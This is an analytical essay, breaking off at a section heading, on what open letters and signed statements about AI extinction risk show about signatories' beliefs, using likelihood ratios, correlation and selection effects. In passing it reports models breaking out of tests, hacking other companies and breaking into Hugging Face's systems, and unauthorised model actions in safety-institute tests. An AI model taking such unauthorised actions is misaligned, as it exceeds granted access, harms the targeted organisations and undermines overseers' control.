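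In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The letter put its most alarming points as questions, such as whether people should build minds that might eventually replace them. Signing therefore meant supporting a pause, but not necessarily believing that AI would replace anyone. In the first days, the public list included China's president, Xi Jinping, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. The Institute then held back new names until its staff could check them.

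Two months later the Center for AI Safety asked people to agree to a single sentence, with no specific policy attached. It confirmed each name by email or personal contact. The sentence is about priorities, but calling for a risk to be reduced makes sense only if the risk exists, so anyone who accepts the sentence as written also accepts that there is some risk, though not that it is any particular size. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could sign sincerely, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

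In the headline of its press release, the Center announced a warning that the risk of extinction from AI was "on scale with nuclear war". This was a stronger claim than the sentence the signatories had signed, in which they agreed that the risk should be a priority "alongside" nuclear war and pandemics. Two dangers can both deserve priority even if one is a hundred times more likely than the other.

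In its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute demanded far more than in its pause letter, because the ban it called for had no end date. According to the Center for AI Safety, the statement's signatories endorsed prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all of humanity at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

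An introduction above the statement lists concerns that people have raised, from economic obsolescence to extinction. Nolan attributes several of these concerns to the signatories, but the statement they signed contains none of them. A signatory might expect superintelligence to kill everyone, or only to put most people out of work. Even someone who considers superintelligence impossible could sign, since banning it would then mean giving up nothing.

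The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers many more issues. According to the Institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition drafted it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. One of its 33 principles repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence. Others would protect children from manipulative chatbots, require labels on AI-generated content, and make executives criminally liable for some harms. The first endorsers included the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A union's endorsement is a decision by the organisation and doesn't show what each teacher or actor believes.

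The PDF version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that the signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so an endorser could reject several of them. Only the Institute signed the preamble, which warns of a race to replace humans. The website version, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), prints the names of Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and others just above the same preamble, and omits both the Institute's signature and the line about the "spirit" of the principles. Readers of the website could easily conclude that every signatory had endorsed every word.

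The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, endorsed the declaration but explained its reservations in a supplementary statement. The institute supports the spirit of the principles but focuses on work. It asks people not to treat the adoption of AI as inevitable, and insists that the technology has limits and does not supersede the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs need. People who fear extinction usually think AI will become extraordinarily capable, but the institute endorsed the same declaration while stressing how much AI can't do.

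Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), a petition for the general public, reduces the declaration further, to five short headings such as "Keep Humans in Charge", with a link to the full text. People who sign it are endorsing headings that hardly anyone opposes. The petition asks for an email address, a name and a country, and aims for a million signatures.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) differs from the other four because its signatories work for the companies that build the most powerful AI. It warns of a "real risk" that AI that automates AI research will improve faster than anyone can understand or control. It also calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow this down deliberately. The warning is a factual claim, so a signature is testimony that people might lose control of AI. But the text does not mention extinction, and people could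 lose control and later regain it.

Signing a request for a way to slow AI doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). A company can ask for a way to slow AI and keep accelerating without contradicting itself if it thinks the time to slow down hasn't come.

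*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), an online copy of the list from the first day, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of all signatories are anonymous. An anonymous entry shows that an employee was willing to be counted but not identified. Outsiders can't ask that person what they meant or check whether they work in safety research or software sales.

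### How a short text gathers names

Each claim in a text can put off some people who accept the rest. If N people consider signing a text that makes claims A₁ to Aₙ, and each of them signs only if they accept all of it, the largest possible number of names is:

N × P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Here P(A₁) is the share of people who accept the first claim, and each later term is the share who accept the next claim among those who accept all the earlier ones. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 researchers think people could lose control of AI, half of those think this could kill everyone, and 40% of those who think it could kill everyone also want a ban. A statement that mentions only loss of control could get 800 signatures. Adding extinction would reduce the number to 400, and also adding a call for a ban would reduce it to 160.

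With the shortest text, readers would see 800 names but couldn't tell that half of those people think AI could kill everyone, because the list would look the same if none of them did. Neither critics nor campaigners can therefore infer from the missing word "extinction" whether the signatories accept or reject the idea.

Ambiguous wording has a similar effect. If a phrase can mean either R or S, someone who accepts only R can sign alongside someone who accepts only S. Together they assert only "R or S", which is weaker than either claim alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found an example in *Pacing the Frontier*, which says society may need time to "address emerging risks". He suspects the public will take this to mean today's problems, such as models that break out of tests and hack other companies, while many signatories mean machines that spread across continents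 and crush humanity.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares's criticism and agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and right. In his view, the letter says about as much as it could without losing important signatories. He thinks it helped that the letter asks for preparation instead of immediate action, uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and does not spell out the threat to human existence. Soares would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also liked that version better, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories.

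These choices make the list a poor guide to what its signatories think about extinction, even if many of them are very worried. Suppose that a researcher who puts the risk of extinction above 10% has a 60% chance of signing *Pacing the Frontier*, and one who considers the risk negligible has a 50% chance, because both want a way to slow AI down in an emergency. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of the worried view. If we initially thought the two views equally likely, it would raise our credence that the researcher is worried from 50% to about 55%. For the *Statement on AI Risk*, the chances of signing might be 60% and 10%, and a signature would raise our credence to about 86%. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would also have to reflect the difference in wording between the two statements.

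Signers often give better evidence of their views than the signature itself. Evan Hubinger's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* shows only that he wants the tools to exist, but he has separately put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the six-step argument about power-seeking AI and now works at Anthropic, also signed, and used the comment space to direct readers to his essay on restraining AI development.

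### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of the signatories they interviewed thought AI was about to threaten humanity's existence. Many doubted that companies would pause, or that six months would make much difference. A common concern was that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to release products, and those interviewed hoped the letter would make the public and governments pay attention.

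These signatories used the letter to start a discussion. They signed a demand they did not expect anyone to meet, which is common in politics and not dishonest. But it means that even the demand was not a reliable guide to what they wanted, let alone to what they believed about extinction. The interviews covered only a small part of a list that eventually had more than 30,000 names, and people who signed with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves, so we can't use the interviews to estimate what share of all signatories had such doubts.

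The letter also cited a dozen pieces of research, including work by people who had not signed it. Reuters reported within days that four experts objected to the way it used their work. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had helped write a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, complained that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that suited the Institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued that the AI already in use could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she pointed out that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Citing a paper shows that a campaigner found it useful, but the people who wrote it may disagree with the campaign.

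The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, but he wrote on his blog in June 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He wrote this after seeing newspapers report that industry leaders were warning of extinction. He had taken the statement to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger that people should take seriously without panicking.

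Schneier's reading is hard to reconcile with the word "extinction", which appears in the first half of the 22-word statement. But the examples that follow it suggest something milder, since most pandemics have come nowhere near killing everyone. If a careful writer could misread the statement, some other signatories may have too, though one case doesn't show how many. Hinton, Bengio and others on the list have warned about extinction in their own words, so their testimony doesn't depend on how they read the statement.

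*Pacing the Frontier* gives the fullest record of motives, because signatories could add personal comments. The copy that akrolsmir saved contains 70 of them, and the reasons differ enormously:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls it suicidal to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them.
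- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast yet, but wants the option to slow down.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely and wants safeguards against the worst ones.
- Dawn Song of Meta says that people may never need to slow AI down, and that doing it badly could cause more harm than good.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI supports the goal on condition that the United States keeps its lead.
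- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation, and lists dangers to jobs, democracy and the environment as well as to safety.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his endorsement "a bit" conflicted, because he is wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology.

Someone who counted only signatures would treat all eight as the same. Searching the comments for key words would not work either. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, for example, uses the word "existential" about American support for the effort, which he thinks the world's liberty and prosperity depend on. The comments are good evidence that motives vary but weak evidence of how common each motive is, because only about 6% of the first day's signatories left one, and people with strong or unusual views may have been more likely to do so.

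People may agree with a text and still not sign it. They may dislike a single word, think they lack the expertise, fear for their jobs or prefer to stay out of public arguments. Others are never invited. A missing name is therefore ambiguous unless the person explains it. The Center for AI Safety noted in its 2023 press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, and LeCun has explained his absence by repeatedly rejecting the warnings in public.

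### The case for short statements

A short public statement can reveal opinions that people have kept to themselves. The Center for AI Safety gave this as a purpose of its one-sentence 2023 statement, explaining that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know that they know it.

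Suppose ten colleagues are all worried about a project, but each will speak up only if at least five others do. Nobody speaks, so each sees nine people who seem content and may conclude that the worry is unusual. An organiser can collect the ten names privately and publish them together. All ten are then willing to speak because they know the others are worried too, even though they have learned nothing new about the project.

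Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said they signed to make support for coordination on AI visible to others. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thinks coordination becomes possible once people at different companies, and in both China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. A statement meant to show such agreement has to be short, because a thousand people are unlikely to agree on ten pages of text.

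At least one forecaster changed his estimates partly because of the statement. thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, became considerably more hopeful that people would handle the technology wisely. He was also responding to other evidence from the previous two months. It was reasonable to update on the list, because it showed that many signatories were willing to support coordination in public, but it contained no new facts about how a very capable AI would behave.

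### The case against

Critics object that such statements don't explain how to carry out what they demand. When the October 2025 statement appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball complained that it didn't explain how a ban on superintelligence would work, and that a ban would be hard to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus motivates people to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. This is consistent with his earlier complaint about a missing method, because *Pacing the Frontier* is a request to develop one.

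A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is. Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. *Pacing the Frontier* says that a better future "is not guaranteed", which is consistent with all of these estimates. Soares compares this to engineers who disagree in the same way about whether a bridge will collapse, and begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could make commuting much better. People would expect the engineers to close the bridge. The comparison is fair to experts who hold those views, but the list of signatories doesn't show how many of them do.

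The lack of reasons may be the most serious weakness for a reader deciding what to believe. Goldman's novice can learn something by watching how experts answer each other's objections, but a one-sentence statement contains no argument for critics to answer. The policy analyst Tim Fist noted that *Pacing the Frontier* offers no evidence of the risks that would convince lawmakers. thezvi accepts this but thinks including such evidence in the letter would have been a serious mistake. Every argument added to a text is another that a potential signatory might reject.

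Organisers could avoid part of this tradeoff by keeping the shared text short and asking signatories optional questions, such as how likely they think extinction is by 2100 and what their main reason for signing was. They could publish the answers without names, so that answering would put a cautious employee at no more risk than signing. Readers could then see whether a thousand signatures came from people who put the risk at 20% or at one in a million. Organisers who want the most alarming headline might not welcome the answers, which could show that most signatories were worried about something else.

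## How far the number and standing of signatories should count

Even if everyone who signed a warning about AI meant the same thing by it, readers would still have to decide how much the number and reputations of the signatories should count. In *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) distinguish the argument that a view deserves attention because many people hold it from the argument that it is correct for that reason. They say the second is arguably a fallacy, because a single scientist with better evidence can be right when thousands disagree.

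Of the 854 scientists who had signed a commentary in *Nature* calling for an end to the term "statistical significance", 248 replied to a survey. Of those, 83% had thought that signing would draw attention to the argument, and 31% had thought it would make the argument more convincing. The philosopher Agnes Callard signs no petitions because she thinks philosophers should persuade only by the quality of their arguments. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who recounts her view in *Philosopher* (2019), disagrees with her.

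Callard's rule suits people who can follow the argument, but readers who can't would throw away evidence by ignoring what better-informed people believe. The strength of that evidence depends on how the organisers gathered the names and on what the signatories know.

### The missing denominator

The Center for AI Safety describes the people who signed its extinction statement as "a historic coalition of experts". There were just over 350 of them at first. Suppose that the field has 20,000 researchers, about the number AI Impacts wrote to in 2023, and that all 350 signatories belong to it. If half the field agreed with the statement, the organisers needed signatures from 3.5% of the 10,000 who agreed. If 5% agreed, they needed signatures from 35% of 1,000. An energetic organiser could manage either, so the same list could come from a field where half the researchers agree or from one where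 5% do.

In general, if N is the size of the field, a the share who agree, and s the share of those people who sign:

number of signatures = N × a × s

With 350 signatures and 20,000 researchers, a × s is 1.75%. We don't know a or s separately, so the share who agree could be anywhere from 1.75% to 100%.

A list of signatories is good evidence of a whole group's position when most of the group has signed. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatures were enough to show, without a survey, that most of the staff were willing to back that demand. No statement about extinction has been signed by anything close to that share of AI researchers.

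*Pacing the Frontier*, in which AI company staff asked for ways to slow AI development, is easier to judge than most statements because outsiders can estimate how many people work at each company. thezvi reproduces estimates that Andrew Trask made on the evening of the launch:

| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
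| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" on the need to be able to slow down. The table can't show whether he is right, because about 96% of the staff had not signed, but many of them may have agreed, and Trask counted on the first day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a total of 1,324 signatories five days later, compared with 1,224 when thezvi wrote.

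The percentages may also be inaccurate, because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and some employees don't have one. The figure for Google is especially doubtful. Trask compared 199 signatories with a group of 10,219 people, which is far too few to be the whole of Google. But the signatories listed in *Pacing the Frontier* include a security officer from Google Cloud and many software engineers who name only Google as their employer. Some of the 199 therefore probably don't belong to the group of 10,219, which would make 1.9% too high for DeepMind.

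The counts of signatories and total staff both include people who don't do research, so comparing them is a poor way to learn what AI researchers think. Anthropic's signatories include a recruiter and a public-sector account executive, and its total staff includes many more people in such jobs. If 1,500 of its employees did research and 400 of them had signed, the share among its researchers would be 27%. These two figures are invented, but the true share among senior researchers may well be much higher than 9.8%. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff and that "a lot more than 4%" of the biggest names signed.

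Organisers could solve much of this problem by saying how many people they invited and how many declined. If they invited people at random, the result would be close to a survey, which is a better measure of opinion than any list of volunteers.

### How many opinions a list contains

Mathematics gives some support for trusting large numbers of signatories. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet considered a jury that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each juror is right more than half the time, and they judge independently, the majority is more reliable than any single juror and becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right about 65% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time.

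This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, is hard to apply to a list of signatories. A list records only the yes votes, so it doesn't show what the majority thinks. Adding jurors also makes the majority less likely to be right if each juror does worse than chance. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time. AI researchers have had no feedback on predictions of extinction, so we can't assume that they do better than chance.

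Independence is the condition that most clearly fails. Suppose an expert has a 51% chance of signing if the danger is serious and a 49% chance if it isn't. Each independent signature would then multiply the odds of serious danger by only 1.04, but 1,000 of them would multiply the odds by more than a hundred million billion. No petition can justify that much certainty, so the opinions of 1,000 signatories must be far from independent.

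Statisticians can express this overlap as a correlation. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, that each expert's error has a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's mistake says nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same mistake. To find the variance of their average, we add n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by n²:

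variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be worth as much as the n correlated ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Names on the list | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

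If the signatories' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, a list of 1,000 names is worth about ten independent opinions. The first 100 names are worth 9.2, and the other 900 add only 0.7. However long the list gets, it can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent opinions, which is ten in this case. Clemen and Winkler studied such limits for experts with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein describe the answer as surprising, because one more expert usually adds very little.

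Nobody has measured ρ for people who sign statements about AI. The formula also assumes that experts give numerical estimates and that every pair of estimates is equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide to how much a signature should count. But there are good reasons to think that ρ is well above zero for *Pacing the Frontier*.

The statement's signatories mostly relied on the same evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow automated AI research, and the statement makes the same point in almost the same words. About a week before the launch, the industry learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that OpenAI also helped to shape the wording. Johnston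 found the agreement striking because the companies are bitter rivals. Their rivalry makes a coordinated pretence less likely, but rivals can still read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Ilya Sutskever, for instance, signed as a member of Safe Superintelligence, but he used to work at OpenAI, as did several of Anthropic's founders.

Pressure from colleagues can also make opinions look more alike than they are. Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, warns of "covert coercion" when academic leaders encourage their staff to sign, because junior researchers' careers depend on those leaders. Anthropic's chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company endorsed it. That may have persuaded some employees to sign, but the pressure can't have been very strong if about 90% of the staff had not signed by the end of the first day.

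Agreement counts for more when people base it on different evidence. Suppose 500 signatories come from each of two professions, and their opinions have a correlation of 0.1 within each profession and none between the two. Each group is then worth 9.8 independent opinions, so the whole list is worth nearly 20, twice as much as 1,000 people from one profession. Adding a few dozen people who had looked at other evidence would therefore strengthen the list more than adding thousands from the same professions.

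Climate science shows what such evidence looks like. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores provide separate evidence of warming that doesn't depend on which opinions are fashionable among scientists. This is the reason to reject the suspicion of a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), who wonders whether the views of 10,000 climate scientists might really be those of 20 people "amplified out of fear". The suspicion isn't absurd, because by the formula it would take a correlation of only 0.05 between the scientists' errors. For extinction by AI, the evidence consists mostly of one family of arguments and a growing number of incidents with recent models. If a thousand people find the same argument convincing, a newcomer has a good reason to read it, but their agreement shouldn't be counted as a thousand separate arguments.

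### Who on a list knows what

A prediction that AI will kill everyone combines claims about several subjects, and no profession studies all of them.

| Part of the claim | Who is likely to know most | What they usually can't tell from their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: how powerful AI will become | Computer scientists who build it | What people will do with it |
| Controllability: whether people could correct or stop it | AI safety researchers | How systems far beyond today's would behave |
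| Spread through society: how soon people would depend on it | Economists | Whether AI would follow instructions |
| Political response: whether governments would act in time | Political scientists, with forecasters for near-term questions | Whether the technical warnings are right |

Most of the famous signatories of the extinction statement are computer scientists, whose knowledge is strongest on the first row. Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists belonged mostly to the third row. Expertise on one part can't make up for ignorance of another. Suppose a scientist is certain that extremely capable AI is coming and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will lose control of it, but can only put the chance that society then fails to recover between 1% and 80%. The probability of disaster is then between 0.5% and 40%, and knowing more about computing would hardly narrow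 that range.

Covid-19 raised the same difficulty. Ioannidis pointed out in 2020 that infectious disease specialists might not know enough about economics or the social effects of lockdowns, and economists might know little about viruses. Signatories from both professions know more together than those from either one alone. But each person signs the whole text, so readers can't tell which parts a signatory is vouching for and which parts the signatory is taking on trust.

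Philosophers don't have special knowledge of any row in the table. They can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether a word such as "goal" changes its meaning along the way, which matters in a field that relies so heavily on argument. Good forecasters know how often confident predictions fail, though they have no track record of predicting events like extinction. Celebrities are on these lists to attract attention. Prince Harry's signature on the 2025 call to ban superintelligence did that, and it also showed that worrying about AI had become respectable outside the field, but it isn't evidence of how AI will behave.

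Prizes can mislead more than fame does, because they reward real ability. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a response to Anthropic's public share offering, declares that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. Its signatories include Sheldon Lee Glashow, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, and the mathematician Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal. They may have read the pledges carefully, but anyone could do that, and exceptional ability in physics or mathematics gives them little advantage in judging these claims. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, and the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich have more relevant knowledge.

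### Whether safety researchers count for less

The second row of the table matters most for the usual account of the danger, in which people lose control of AI. Critics object to relying on the safety researchers in that row, because worried people are the most likely to choose that career. If 90% of these researchers would be worried in a dangerous world and 80% in a safe one, one researcher's worry has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125.

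The usual reply is that specialists in any hazard choose their subject. Volcanologists are unusually interested in eruptions, but people living near a volcano would not ignore their warnings for that reason. If we discounted everyone who had chosen to study a danger, we would have to rely on people who had not studied it.

The reply is right about ignorance, but its comparison overlooks differences between the two fields. People become volcanologists because volcanoes interest them, and they needn't already believe that a particular mountain is about to erupt. They can also check their predictions against actual eruptions. Many early AI safety researchers, by contrast, joined the field because an argument had already convinced them that AI might destroy humanity. In that respect they were more like people who investigate UFOs because they believe aliens have landed. They may still be right,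 but the number of them who are worried is little evidence of the risk.

Selection distorts opinions much more than it distorts records of what happened. When the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by models in its tests, critics could question how it had set up the tests or classified the results, and sceptical researchers could run similar ones. Readers can therefore give safety researchers' findings a lot of weight and their general level of alarm much less.

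People who changed their minds are also more informative. Hinton spent decades building the technology before he began warning about extinction in 2023. That career tends to attract people who are enthusiastic about AI, so selection explains his worry less well. A safety researcher who starts out worried and becomes less so after studying the evidence is informative for the same reason. Selection also affects reassurance from people who build AI, because someone who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone has a strong reason not to take a job building it.

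### Padded lists and eminent lists

The Oregon Petition is the classic example of a long list of signatories that carried little weight. A small private institute in Oregon began collecting signatures for it in 1998. The petition denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming from greenhouse gases. It eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees, but a bachelor's degree in a field such as engineering was enough to qualify, and the organisers themselves counted only 39 climatologists. Pranksters had at one point added Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls. Critics estimated that roughly ten million Americans had a qualifying degree, which would mean that 0.3% of them had signed.

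The National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, answered similar lists of scientists who doubted evolution with a joke. Its Project Steve, which began in 2003, accepts only scientists called Steve or a variant such as Stephanie, and has gathered more than 1,400. A person's first name has nothing to do with their opinion of evolution, so the Steves are a rough sample of all scientists. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so 1,400 Steves suggest that at least 140,000 scientists would sign if anyone could. By the same reasoning, a list of 1,000 doubters should contain about ten Steves.

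Unlike the Oregon Petition, the extinction statement has a list of names that the Center for AI Safety checked, and many of its signatories are among the most accomplished people in the relevant field. Two statements from the covid-19 pandemic are a closer comparison, because eminent scientists signed both and the two contradicted each other. In October 2020 the Great Barrington Declaration called for protecting people at high risk while most others returned to normal life. The John Snow Memorandum replied that this might not be achievable and that aiming for immunity through infection was unethical.

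Which list was longer depends on what we count. By April 2021 the declaration's website reported more than 760,000 members of the public, nearly 14,000 scientists and 42,000 medical practitioners. But it gave names and affiliations for only 443 scientists, while the memorandum's website gave 3,600 names. Ioannidis, in *Citation impact and social media visibility*, tried in 2022 to compare the signatories' standing instead. He looked up whether they were among the most cited scientists in their fields:

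| Group | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 21 of 47 (45%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Random sample of other signatories | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2 of 27 (7%) |

Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was clearly not a fringe view compared with the memorandum, and that the memorandum's supporters may have seemed dominant because they had many more followers on Twitter. Gelman objected that the study doesn't measure what it set out to measure, which is whether the declaration was a minority view among experts. That would require knowing what experts in general thought, and Ioannidis looked only at people who had signed. His database of highly cited scientists covered roughly the top 2% of eight million authors, or about 160,000 people, and we can infer almost nothing about the views of the rest from the fact that 21 of them were key signatories.

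The surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac, criticized another part of the study in *John Ioannidis vs. the "science Kardashian"* (Orac, 2022). Ioannidis had used the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the number of followers their citations would predict. Gorski pointed out that the index's inventor had meant it as satire. Gelman at first took the whole study for satire too, until commenters convinced him that it was at least partly serious.

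Even reliable citation counts would not show who was right. Among the most cited key signatories, only the declaration's included experts in philosophy and meteorology, and only the memorandum's included experts in virology. More importantly, both lists included outstanding scientists, and at most one side could be right about whether targeted protection was achievable. A reader who saw only one list might have thought the question was settled. The table also shows that the top names on a list are a poor guide to the rest, so we can infer little about the typical signatory of a statement on AI from the fame of Hinton and Bengio.

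### Counter-statements and refusals

In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the professional body for people who work in computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. More than 1,300 people signed it, almost four times as many as had first signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier. By number of signatures alone, the optimists were ahead at least until October 2025, when a call to ban superintelligence attracted over 50,000.

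The two lists from 2023 have the same weaknesses. The society had about 70,000 members, so fewer than 2% of them signed the letter, even if every signatory was a member. Working in computing can mean managing databases or teaching programming, which gives no special knowledge of whether advanced AI would stay under control. We also can't subtract one list from the other to find the balance of opinion, because we don't know how many people agreed with each text but didn't sign. The letter does show that many professionals were willing to reject the existential warning publicly, so nobody could reasonably describe the extinction statement as the unanimous view of people who work with computers.

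People and companies that don't sign a letter sometimes explain their views elsewhere. Yann LeCun said he didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he disagreed with its premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign it either, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Counting missing names would put them on the same side. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending AI models that anyone can download. Willison notes that Anthropic was absent and published its own position three days later, warning of misuse but saying it had never advocated a ban on such models.

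Without an explanation, a missing name is usually very weak evidence that a researcher disagrees with a statement. If 3.5% of the researchers who agree with it sign, and nobody else does, a missing name multiplies the odds that a particular researcher agrees by 0.965. That would lower a credence of 50% to about 49%. A refusal is much stronger evidence if the organisers personally asked someone who often signs such texts. If that person had a 90% chance of signing a text they agreed with, a refusal multiplies the odds by 0.1 and lowers the credence from 50% to about 9%.

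Silence is even weaker evidence when speaking is risky. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Reading the staff's earlier silence as confidence would have been a mistake. *Pacing the Frontier* reduced this problem by accepting anonymous signatures, which made silence a little more informative.

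The absence of a whole group can be stronger evidence than the absence of one person. thezvi found Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, conspicuously missing from the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. If xAI had 1,000 employees, and they had signed at the rate Trask estimated for Google, about 19 would have signed. Chance could hardly explain a gap that large. The staff may have been less worried than people at other companies, or more afraid of their employer, or the organisers may have had no contacts there. The gap doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason to ask the staff.

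### What a list can establish

A few serious AI researchers who say AI could cause human extinction are enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher thinks so. This is true however large the field is, and even if those researchers influenced one another. The 2023 extinction statement refuted the claim in this way, with Hinton and Bengio near the top of its list of signatories.

A view can be called "fringe" because the people who hold it have little standing or because few people hold it. A list of eminent signatories can show that a view has supporters of high standing, but the view may still be rare. Ioannidis showed that the Great Barrington Declaration had such supporters, and Gelman was right that this didn't show how many there were. For AI, surveys are better evidence of how many people hold a view than the signed statements are.

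Showing that a concern has respectable supporters can help in politics. One of thezvi's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, says that officials don't know which issues are important, and that credible public signals give them cover to act. Another reader doubts that *Pacing the Frontier* will have much influence, citing physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but had little political influence even though their field had built the bomb.

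How much a list of signatories should change someone's view of the danger itself depends on what they expected before they saw it. Someone who had assumed that only science-fiction fans feared extinction by AI learns something important from the 2023 statement, and should raise their estimate of the risk if that assumption was the main reason it was low. Another thousand names from the same companies should change very little for someone who already knew that Hinton and Bengio were worried.

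## How signatories' interests bear on their credibility

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and all three run companies that sell AI. Critics have often cited this as a reason to ignore the warning. A person's interest in a claim can make their word weaker evidence for it, but doesn't make the claim false.

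### When an interest matters

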